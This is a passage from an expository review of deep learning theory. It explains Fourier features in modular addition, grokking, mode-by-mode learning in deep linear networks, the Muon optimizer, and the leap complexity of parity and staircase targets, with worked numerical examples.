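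Later work has looked for a description that covers both algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that Clock and Pizza networks compute the same map, from a pair of positions on circles to the position of the sum, through different intermediate steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which a number's remainders after division by several others can together identify it. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the paper estimates that about log p frequencies can be enough. For p = 113 that is 4.7, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found, although the estimate depends on undetermined constants. These descriptions hold for more networks because they leave out detail, so a researcher would still need to know whether a network was a Clock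 or a Pizza to predict the effect of removing one neuron.

### Why a large margin leads to waves

Theorists have mostly studied a simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention. Its neurons square their input, so each neuron adds

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are its lists of weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which weights give the largest margin. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score, on whichever question has the smallest gap. Multiplying all the weights by ten would enlarge it, so the comparison holds the overall size of the weights fixed. An earlier theorem justifies the question: with a very weak penalty on large weights, the network with the lowest loss also has nearly the largest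 margin possible for its size.

Squaring gives u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b, and only the last term depends on both numbers, so only that term can help to identify their sum. Any list of p weights can also be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Let U(k), V(k) and W(k) be the heights of the waves in u, v and w. Morwani and colleagues showed that, on average over all questions, a neuron with well-aligned waves contributes to the margin in proportion to

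U(1)V(1)W(1) + U(2)V(2)W(2) + …

The limit on the neuron's size applies to the sum of the squares of these heights, but each term is a product of three heights. As a result, a neuron contributes most when it has a single frequency. Suppose a neuron with one frequency contributes 1. Dividing it equally between two frequencies reduces every height by a factor of √2 and each product to about 0.35, for a total of 0.71. With three frequencies, the total is 0.58.

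The network as a whole needs all the frequencies. In the example with p = 7, dividing the same total weight equally among the three frequencies gives a margin of 3.5/3, or about 1.17, compared with 0.38 for k = 1 alone. Any unequal division reduces the margin because it brings some wrong answer's score closer to the right answer's.

The theorem predicts, before training, that every neuron will have one frequency, that every frequency will appear, and the exact size of the margin. Morwani and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 71. Their trained networks approached the predicted margin, and practically every neuron had a single frequency. When they used ReLU neurons and an ordinary weight penalty, which the theorem does not cover, the main frequency still made up about 90% of a typical neuron's power.

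The proof assumes squaring neurons, an unusual weight penalty that suits them, at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and training on all p² questions. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends it to sums of more than two numbers, but the result requires many more neurons, such as 2,944 for adding four numbers modulo 47.

This is a convincing reason for waves to appear at all, but it does not account for the particular network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The theorem predicts 56 frequencies for p = 113, but that network used five. The mismatch could be due to the architecture, activation, penalty or data, which all differ between the two set-ups. Gradient descent may also stop short of the best possible end point, which is what the theorem describes.

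### Which frequency comes first

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, studied how two-layer networks train when their starting weights are very small. At the start, each neuron's output is negligible, so the neurons do not affect one another. Each neuron turns fairly quickly towards the direction that best matches the network's remaining error, but grows only slowly. They call a neuron dormant while it is still small, and measure the match by its utility, which is the average over all inputs of the neuron's output multiplied by the error. The first neuron to reach a substantial size becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons turn towards what is left. The loss falls in steps separated by long flat stretches. Linear networks also learn in this stepwise way.

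For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represented each number a by a fixed pattern of p values, rotated by a places. The pattern is a sum of waves, and X(k) is the size of the wave with frequency k. They proved that a dormant neuron's utility is highest at the frequency with the largest X(k). Once the network has learned that frequency, the frequency no longer contributes to the utility, and the one with the next largest X(k) takes its place. The theory therefore predicts that the network learns frequencies in descending order of X(k), that learning each one lowers the loss by X(k)²/p, and that the minimum waiting time for each is proportional to 1/X(k)³, other things being equal.

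The experiment used p = 20 and a pattern with waves of size 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. Given only this pattern, the formula predicts before training that the loss will start at about 6.56 and fall in steps to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The network learned the three frequencies in that order, and its training curves closely followed a numerical simulation of the theory.

The theory has limits. The network trained on all p² questions, so the result does not address grokking. The analysis assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once, and Kunin and colleagues have proved only for a simple class of linear networks that their procedure matches gradient descent. More importantly, when the inputs are unrelated symbols, as in most experiments, all the X(k) are equal and the theory predicts no order among the frequencies, so it could not have predicted the frequencies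 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 that Nanda and colleagues found.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) brings this kind of analysis closer to practice. It follows the size and phase of every frequency in each neuron of a two-layer network trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

### From memorising to generalising

*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) studies the same kind of two-layer network and builds perfect solutions by combining partial ones algebraically. About 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found matched these constructions exactly. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025), which builds on this work, concedes that the task may have other perfect solutions.

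A later analysis, *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025), also covers grokking and divides training into three stages. At first the hidden neurons barely change, and the output layer memorises the training answers by fitting them with the random features those neurons provide. A perfect fit would leave no error to drive further learning, but weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, and the small remaining error carries information about the right answers back to the hidden neurons. In experiments modulo 71, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

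However, networks can grok without weight decay, as Power and colleagues' division network did. Tian's explanation for such cases is that small starting weights or a large learning rate can give the hidden neurons enough information before the output layer has finished fitting.

In the second stage each hidden neuron learns independently, by climbing an energy function:

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

Here X lists the training questions, w holds the neuron's input weights, σ(Xw) is its activation on every question, and Y holds the answers with their averages subtracted. The energy is high if the neuron's activation differs strongly between questions with different answers. Tian proved that for odd p and squaring neurons, every peak of the energy corresponds to a single frequency, and all the peaks are equally high. Which frequency a neuron learns therefore depends on its initial weights. In the third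 stage, training pushes neurons with similar activations apart, and the remaining error has peaks only at frequencies the network has not yet learned.

Tian also showed that the peaks survive if the network trains on roughly p log p randomly chosen questions. The share of the table it needs should therefore fall in proportion to (log p)/p, which is a factor of about 3.6 between p = 23 and p = 127. The trained networks followed this curve closely for both prime and non-prime p. Because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, it predicts how the threshold changes with p better than it predicts the threshold itself. The learning rate also mattered near the threshold. With p = 127 and 20% of the questions, networks trained at low rates learned frequencies, while those trained at a higher rate memorised.

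The same analysis can predict that features will be absent. If all the training questions have the same answer, the only peaks left are memorising solutions, so no frequencies should form.

These results assume a two-layer network, a squared-error loss, a hidden layer that is wide but not extremely wide, and, for the main theorem, neurons that square their input. Tian sketches an extension to deeper networks but leaves much of it for future work.

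### How much depends on the symmetry

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that although waves can represent modular addition, training need not find them. It also objects that an earlier analysis assumed waves were relevant by writing the weights as waves from the start. A partial answer is that any list of weights can be written as waves, so doing so assumes nothing about the weights, and the theorists still had to prove that each neuron settles on one frequency. But they knew to look at waves because other researchers had already found them in trained networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data, in a two-layer network trained with some wrong labels.

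Waves simplify the mathematics because the task has an exact symmetry. Raising a by 1 raises the answer by 1, modulo p, whatever a and b are. Shifting a wave by one place doesn't change its frequency, so different frequencies hardly interact during training. Other exact symmetries can play the same role. Morwani and colleagues proved a similar theorem for combining permutations of up to five objects. The building blocks there are irreducible representations, the permutation group's counterparts of waves.

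The training data need not be perfectly symmetric, since by Tian's theorem the peaks survive when most of the questions are missing at random. Networks can also generalise on tasks with no overall symmetry. Power and colleagues trained a network to divide a by b when b was odd and to subtract b from a when b was even, and it generalised. On another formula, a³ + ab² + b modulo 97, their networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table. The derivations above cover neither case.

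Ordinary language has no exact symmetry of this kind, although parts of it come close. Most words have no equivalent of adding 1. With numbers, changing "14 degrees" to "15 degrees" usually leaves a weather report plausible, but changing 0 to 1 may make a sentence about ice nonsensical. Kunin and colleagues cite studies that found similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic.

Simon and colleagues compare solvable settings in deep learning to the hydrogen atom, which physicists solved exactly and learned from before turning to harder cases. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in some small, handcrafted settings, so an exact account of modular addition may not be a special case of the theory that language models need. The symmetry of modular addition determines which coordinates make training simple, whereas a theorist studying language would have to find such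 coordinates from the text itself.

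## Deep linear networks: an exact account of what is learned first

For deep linear networks, a standard calculation finds the coordinates that make training simple in the data, and the task needs no symmetry. Removing every curve σ from a network with two layers of weights leaves

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, ŷ is the output, and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. The product W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. It can't even compute XOR. But training changes W₁ and W₂ separately, and that makes learning nonlinear. With one input, one hidden neuron and one output, the network computes ŷ = bax. Doubling both weights quadruples the output, and the speed at which a changes depends on b.

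*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces exact solutions for deep linear networks back to Fukumizu (1998). The best-known solution, from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), gives the time a network takes to learn each part of a task.

### Splitting a task into modes

These parts are called modes. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, illustrate them with networks that learn the properties of living things. A minimal version has two items, canary and salmon, and six properties. Both animals move, grow, eat and have skin, but only canaries fly and only salmon swim. The input is [1, 0] for a canary and [0, 1] for a salmon, and the target output has a one or a zero for each property.

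The singular value decomposition writes this table of items and properties as a sum of modes. Each mode has a pattern over the items, a pattern over the properties, and a strength s, called its singular value. Both patterns have length 1. The table has two modes:

- The shared mode treats the two animals alike, with the item pattern (1, 1)/√2. It mainly stands for the four properties they have in common, and its strength is 3.
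- The difference mode has the item pattern (1, −1)/√2. It sets flying against swimming, and its strength is 1.

We can check the strengths by multiplying the table by each item pattern and measuring the length of the result. The shared pattern gives √2 for each of the four common properties and 1/√2 each for flying and swimming, so the length is √(8 + 1) = 3. For the difference pattern, the common properties cancel and only flying and swimming contribute, so the length is √(½ + ½) = 1.

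In a larger example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the modes that separate bird from fish or tree from flower, because broad distinctions account for more of the data than fine ones.

### How one mode grows

The exact solution assumes a squared-error loss and training steps small enough to treat as continuous. It also assumes that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally strong, as the two animals are here. Finally, it assumes that the starting weights are small and aligned with the data, so that each mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer and does not mix with the others.

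Each mode then depends on only two numbers, its weight a in the first layer and its weight b in the second. The network's current version of the mode has strength u = ab, and its share of the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule of calculus gives

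τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

A mode grows slowly while u is small, because each layer's progress depends on the other layer's weight. Growth then speeds up, and it stops as u approaches s. From a starting strength u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

and the mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 0.001, the shared mode (s = 3) gets there at about 1.33τ and the difference mode (s = 1) at about 3.45τ. The network's score for "salmon can fly" is u₁/6 − u₂/2, and for "canary can fly" it is u₁/6 + u₂/2:

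| Time | Shared mode, u₁ | Difference mode, u₂ | "Canary can fly" | "Salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1τ | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2τ | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 3τ | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4τ | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 6τ | 3.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Halfway through training, the network gives salmon a score of almost 0.5 for flying, although no training example showed a flying salmon. It has learned what animals have in common but not yet how salmon differ from animals that fly. The 2018 paper compares such temporary errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

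The loss falls from 5 to about 0.5, nearly levels off, and then falls to zero. While the loss is nearly level, the network is close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Theorists therefore call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In a network with a single weight matrix, the modes instead obey τ du/dt = s − u, so starting from zero they all reach half their final strength at 0.69τ, regardless of s.

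Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each, starting from small random weights that did not meet the alignment condition. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both a linear network and a nonlinear one with tanh activations. They warned that the match with the nonlinear network probably depended on the task.

### Which modes are missing

The formula predicts what the network has not yet learned at a given time, as well as the order in which it learns. If training stops at 2τ, the network has a strong mode for animals and almost nothing that separates canaries from salmon. A researcher who inspected it then might conclude that it could not represent the difference, even though it would have learned it with more training.

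Some modes never appear. When inputs and outputs have no correlation along some direction, s is zero and the equation becomes τ du/dt = −2u², so the mode's initial strength slowly decays. A narrow hidden layer also excludes modes. A network with ten hidden neurons can hold at most ten modes, and Saxe and colleagues note that the only stable outcome is for it to keep the ten strongest. The toy model of superposition did much the same when its features were dense.

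Noise in the data can hide a mode too. In 2018, Saxe and colleagues considered a category of K items that tend to share M features, hidden in a table of N items and F features. Each shared feature occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. They defined the category's coherence as

C = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × KM/√(NF)

and showed that the network does not learn the category at all if C is 1 or less. Take 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. A category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network picks it up. With 30 items and 30 features, the coherence is 0.71 and the network misses it. For this artificial data, the formula answers the question raised earlier about the weather neuron, namely how rare a pattern has to be before training fails to produce a feature for it.

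The theory does not predict what any single neuron will do. The solution fixes the hidden layer only up to a rotation, which depends on the starting weights. Because a linear network does not apply a nonlinearity σ to each neuron separately, two networks can learn the same modes at the same times but spread them over their neurons differently.

### What strengthens the preference for few modes

The number of modes with non-zero strength is the rank of the network's matrix. Gradient descent from small weights raises the rank one step at a time, which researchers call a low-rank preference. Simon and colleagues list small starting weights, depth, noise and weight decay as factors that strengthen this preference.

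Smaller starting weights separate the modes more cleanly. When the shared mode reaches half strength, the difference mode is at 25% of its final strength if u₀ was 0.1, 1.4% if u₀ was 0.001, and 0.014% if u₀ was one millionth.

For a network with L weight matrices, under the same kind of assumptions, the equation becomes

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

With three matrices and u₀ = 0.001, the two modes reach half strength at about 3.1τ and 9.1τ. When the shared mode reaches half strength, the difference mode is at 0.3%, compared with 1.4% for two matrices. In a deeper network, growth depends more steeply on a mode's current size, so a mode that falls behind stays small for longer.

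Weight decay can remove a mode for good. If the loss includes a penalty of (μ/2)(a² + b²), the two-layer equation becomes

τ du/dt = 2u(s − μ − u)

so a mode ends at strength s − μ, or disappears if s is below μ. With μ = 1.5, the shared mode settles at 1.5 and the difference mode dies out. However long training continued, the network would give canaries and salmon the same score for flying, 0.25.

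The evidence on how noise affects learning is mixed. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) argues that the noise from training on small batches of data draws networks towards simpler subnetworks. It cites work by Wang and Jacot on linear networks with weight decay, in which noise causes jumps from high rank to low rank but not back. But Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that noise does not fundamentally alter the stepwise pattern, and that the noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. Both findings can hold, since noise might affect which modes survive a long training run without changing the order in which the network learns them.

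### What training conserves

The two equations for a and b imply that a² and b² change at the same rate, so gradient flow keeps a² − b² at its starting value. This follows from a symmetry: multiplying a and dividing b by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. For whole matrices, the conserved quantity is W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (2025) notes that such laws hold for any loss function, and calls this surprising because conservation laws are expected in frictionless mechanical systems, not in a process that keeps reducing the loss. ReLU networks have fewer such laws. The formulas in *Keep the Momentum* (2024) show that each hidden neuron conserves the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proved that linear and ReLU networks have no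 independent conservation laws beyond those commonly reported. Weight decay breaks these laws by shrinking a² − b² towards zero, and large or noisy steps can break them too. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that practical training can therefore erase traces of the starting weights that gradient flow would preserve.

The conserved quantity matters because it can cancel the preference for strong modes. Writing c for a² − b², the equation for a mode becomes

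τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) (s − u)

With c = 0, this is the earlier equation. With a² = 10 and b = 0 at the start, the square root stays close to 10 for both animal modes, and both reach half strength at about 0.07τ. The first layer hardly changes, which is a case of lazy training. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the full matrix problem for layers of unequal scale, provided the imbalance is the same in every hidden direction. They note that training can be lazy even from small weights if the layers differ enough in scale. So small starting weights alone do not guarantee that a network will learn strong modes first.

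### Random and pretrained starts

An aligned start is the hardest assumption to accept, because someone setting it up would already have to know the modes of the data. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, replaced it with first-layer weights in random directions and a second layer of zeros. They found two phases. The network's directions first turn towards those of the data, while the loss stays at its initial value because the weights are still tiny. The strengths then grow, beginning with the largest. If ρ is the scale of the starting weights and τ is 1, then by time t the network has recovered the modes with singular values above roughly

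ln(1/ρ) / 2t

The half-learning formula gives the same rule when u₀ is very small. Training therefore produces alignment, at least here, and it no longer has to be assumed. Simulations with 500-dimensional inputs closely matched the theory.

Martin and colleagues still assume whitened inputs, and their random starting weights have first-layer directions that are perpendicular and equally long. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* gives explicit solutions for ordinary Gaussian starting weights, but only in certain limits. Whitening is a serious restriction for language, where some words are thousands of times more common than others. Some word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from real text, nevertheless follow similar equations.

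If the hidden layer has more neurons than the data have modes, some first-layer weights keep directions from their random initialization. These directions have no effect on the output. Two networks can therefore compute exactly the same function while their weights differ in ways that the data do not determine.

The rule that networks learn stronger patterns first also needs a correction when a network has already had some training. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies a simpler model, in which each input has its own product of weights. If that product starts near zero, the input becomes active only after enough gradient has built up, but an input that pretraining has already made active can be adjusted at once. Predicting what such a network learns next therefore requires knowing its earlier training as well as the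 new data.

### Nonlinear networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the stepwise picture to ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. It measures complexity by the number of units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. For every point where training a narrow network would stop, a wider network has a matching point, typically a saddle, that computes the same function. There are also paths along which a wide network behaves like a narrow one, for instance because several of its neurons have proportional weights. Training can follow these paths from one saddle to the next, adding about one effective unit each time.

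Zhang and colleagues proved that the points and paths exist, but their argument that training follows them is partly heuristic. They also found that not every network learns modes in order of strength. Linear networks learn in separate stages because stronger modes in the data grow faster in every neuron. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, including a simplified form of attention, the stages instead come from differences in the starting weights. A unit's growth rate increases with its size, so a head that happens to start larger becomes large first. With other starting weights, the stages can disappear.

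Proofs for deeper nonlinear networks cover only the beginning of training. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied how a ReLU network with small weights leaves the saddle at zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so in layer 16 it is at least twice any other. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), stepwise learning throughout training is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

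### A learning rule that reverses the order

All of these results assume gradient descent, but developers have begun to train large models, including DeepSeek-V4, with a different rule called Muon. Muon adjusts each weight matrix's update so that all of the update's non-zero singular values are about 1. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version. When a two-layer linear network is trained with this version, a and b grow at a constant rate, so u grows as t² regardless of s. A mode is complete when u reaches s, which takes time proportional to √s. The difference mode would therefore finish first, at time 1, and the shared mode at time 1.73.

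In one test of the full Muon rule on nonlinear networks, a convolutional network learned to recognise handwritten digits in images where the position of one bright pixel also identified the digit. The network relied on the digit's shape for much longer when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, and ended up relying more on the pixel when trained with Muon. Making the pixel brighter reversed the advantage, because the network then learned the pixel first under gradient descent.

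In another experiment, two-layer transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained by gradient descent did nearly as well on the unseen step of −2 as on the step of 2, while the one trained with Muon did badly on −2. These are toy tasks, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train very large models stably with plain stochastic gradient descent. Still, gradient descent and Muon can produce opposite orders of learning on the same data, so a prediction based only on the strength of correlations in the data could get the order backwards.

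## Parities and staircase functions: what gradient descent fails to learn

A deep linear network never learns a pattern along which inputs and outputs are uncorrelated. Networks with a nonlinear activation σ can represent many such patterns, but they learn some much more easily than others. Theorists have studied this difference closely for targets that depend on only a few of many inputs. These targets belong to a wider family, multi-index models, which Simon and colleagues count among the solvable settings of deep learning.

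Let each input be a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the rest. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets:

parity: y = x₁x₂x₃

staircase: y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The parity is +1 if an even number of the three inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. Both targets depend on the same three inputs, and a small network can represent either. The hard part is finding which three inputs matter. With d = 1,000, there are about 166 million possible triples.

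### The first gradient

Take one hidden neuron with output aσ(w · x) and starting weights of size about 1/√d, in a network whose total output is still close to zero. With a squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weight on input i by

η a × average of y xᵢ σ′(w · x)

Suppose the slope of the curve is σ′(s) = c₀ + c₁s + c₂s². For the parity, x₁² is always 1, so yx₁ = x₂x₃. This product averages to zero, and so does its product with any single input, which eliminates the terms with c₀ and c₁. Only the square of w · x contains x₂x₃, with the coefficient 2w₂w₃. The average is therefore 2c₂w₂w₃, which is of order 1/d. The same calculation for the other weights gives:

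| Weight | Parity | Staircase (leading term at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2c₂w₂w₃ | c₀ + c₂ × (sum of all squared weights) |
| w₂ | 2c₂w₁w₃ | c₁w₁ |
| w₃ | 2c₂w₁w₂ | 2c₂w₁(w₂ + w₃) |
| w₄ (irrelevant) | 0 | 2c₂w₁w₄ |

For the parity with d = 1,000, the signal on each relevant weight is about 0.001, ignoring constants. On a single example, y xᵢ σ′ is about 1 in size and its sign is unpredictable. Averaging over n examples reduces this noise to about 1/√n, so the signal exceeds the noise only after roughly d², or a million, examples.

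For the staircase, x₁ alone correlates with y, so w₁ grows immediately. The signal on w₂ contains w₁, so it rises from about 0.03 to order 1 as w₁ grows. Once w₁ and w₂ are both large, the signal on w₃ is strong too. The signal on w₄ stays small because it contains w₄ itself. Training still needs about d examples, because each step on a single example also moves the other weights at random, and the steps must be small enough that those d movements don't overwhelm the network.

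### Leap complexity

Any function of random signs is a sum of products of inputs, each with a coefficient. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a function from the products that appear in it. Put them in some order, count how many new inputs each product adds to those before it, and note the largest count. The leap is the smallest value that any order can achieve:

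Leap = min over orders of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

where Sᵢ is the set of inputs in the i-th product. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the parity a leap of 3. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ also has a leap of 1, because the single inputs come first and the long product then adds nothing new.

The 2022 paper's theorems cover wide two-layer networks trained with a squared-error loss on a number of fresh examples proportional to d. If the leap is above 1, the error stays above a fixed positive value, whatever the learning rates and weight decay. If the leap is 1, training succeeds for almost all choices of the coefficients. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Exchanging x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this function unchanged, so each neuron's weights on x₁ and x₂ stay equal. The network therefore gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient, although the function contains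 only x₁x₃.

The proof of the negative half is easiest to follow for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃. As d grows, the starting weight on any particular input shrinks towards zero. The network learns x₁, but the signal on w₂ is proportional to w₃ and the signal on w₃ is proportional to w₂. Both weights start at zero in the limit, so both stay there, and x₁x₂x₃ never appears in the output. The theorem therefore lets us predict, before training, that the network will learn x₁ but not x₁x₂x₃.

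The exclusion is narrower than it sounds. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues conjectured how many steps a target takes when each step uses one fresh example. For fully connected networks of reasonable size, with a squared-error loss and starting weights that favour no direction, training reaches a small error if and only if the number of steps is at least about

d^max(Leap − 1, 1)

This leaves out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired error, and a negligible set of functions may be exceptions. With a leap of 2, the formula gives d again, so x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ should need only a logarithmic factor more data than the earlier theorem allowed. Larger leaps are much more expensive. For d = 1,000, without constants and logarithms:

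| Target | Leap | Steps, by the conjecture | Examples for methods with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

Adding x₁x₂x₃ to the six-input parity reduces the training needed by a factor of a billion, even though the new target still includes that parity. The last column covers kernel methods, for which only the size of the largest product matters. However, *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) proves that kernel methods can also benefit from a small leap if they repeatedly reweight their inputs.

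Abbe and colleagues proved a more limited result than the conjecture. Their theorem covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on Gaussian inputs rather than random signs, with an extra step that keeps the weights bounded. The target must be a chain of products, each containing the previous one.

The experiments used more ordinary training. One target function took 100 random signs as input and was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, first 9 and first 14 inputs, so the successive leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in four stages, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. The waiting time depended on how many new inputs the network had to find together, whereas in linear networks, which also learn in stages, it depends on the strength of a correlation.

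### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, had proved a similar rule for finding a single hidden direction v. Let w be the learned direction, with both vectors of length 1, and let m = w · v. In the cases they studied, the average loss depends on m alone. Near m = 0 it has the form

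φ(m) = φ(0) − c mᵏ + higher powers, with c > 0

and the lowest power k is the information exponent. A random start in 1,000 dimensions gives an m of about 0.03. The slope of the loss there is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹, so a larger k means a flatter starting region.

When training uses one fresh example at a time, the threshold is of order d examples if k = 1, d log d if k = 2, and dᵏ⁻¹ if k is 3 or more. With far fewer examples, m stays near zero, but it approaches 1 once the number of examples exceeds the threshold by logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the weights stay on a sphere, the gradient noise is moderate and, if k is 3 or more, the steps are small.

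When k = 3 and d = 1,000, the search for the direction takes about a million examples, and the rest of training takes only thousands. Training therefore uses almost all the data while the loss hardly changes. The information exponent describes only this first search, while the leap also covers later ones.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, saw this pattern in parities of 2 to 4 inputs out of 10 to 30. They tried 15 main configurations, including two-layer networks of different widths, as well as small transformers. With a suitable learning rate, every main configuration solved every parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The transformers also needed large enough batches. The error usually stayed at chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

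Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient gradually strengthens the relevant weights during the plateau, although this progress is not visible in the loss. The networks were not searching at random, since a random search would sometimes succeed unusually early, and none of a million repeated runs did.

### Statistical-query lower bounds

Theorists use the statistical-query model to argue that no change of architecture would make parities easy. In this model, an algorithm specifies a property of labelled examples and a tolerance τ, and receives the property's frequency to within τ. It never receives individual examples. Gradient descent resembles such an algorithm because it relies on approximate averages.

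Parities are hard in this model because any two different parities are uncorrelated. The guesses x₁x₂x₄ and x₅x₆x₇ each agree with x₁x₂x₃ on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with two of the three inputs right does no better than one with none right. Barak and colleagues give the resulting bound, which is that finding a parity of k inputs with a constant level of noise takes on the order of dᵏ queries.

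The data contain enough information much earlier, so the obstacle is computation. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, forty random examples would almost certainly rule out every wrong triple, but someone would have to check 166 million triples against them.

The lower bound can be modest for parities of only a few inputs. One explicit version, in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), requires either the number of queries or 1/τ to be at least half the cube root of the number of possible sets. With 1,000 inputs to choose from, that minimum is only 275 for parities of three inputs but about 32 million for parities of ten.

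Algorithms that work with individual examples can escape these bounds. If we write the signs as zeros and ones, a parity becomes a sum modulo 2, and each example is a linear equation. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, then finds the relevant inputs from about d examples. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) notes that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can therefore also solve parities in polynomial time. The networks known to do this have highly artificial designs, and the leap conjecture's condition on the starting weights excludes them. Gaussian elimination fails when a small share of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe that parities with such errors are hard for every algorithm to learn.

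Statistical-query bounds assume a kind of noise that ordinary gradient descent does not have, so they are not strictly theorems about it. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) closes part of this gap by proving directly that standard stochastic gradient descent needs about d^max(k−1, 1) fresh examples, where k is the information exponent. While the signal is weak, the updates behave much like a random walk, which in 1,000 dimensions keeps the correlation with any fixed direction near 0.03. The result covers many architectures, including deep ones, provided that rare, very large gradients do not dominate training. The paper also lists problems for which statistical-query bounds overstate how hard learning is for gradient descent.

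### Unlearnable by which algorithm?

A small change to the training procedure can remove some of these barriers. Suppose that y = z³ − 3z, where z = v · x is Gaussian and v is the hidden direction. The average of yz is zero, and the information exponent is 3. But the average of y³z is 324, so a method that uses y³ in place of y gets a signal about v at the first step.

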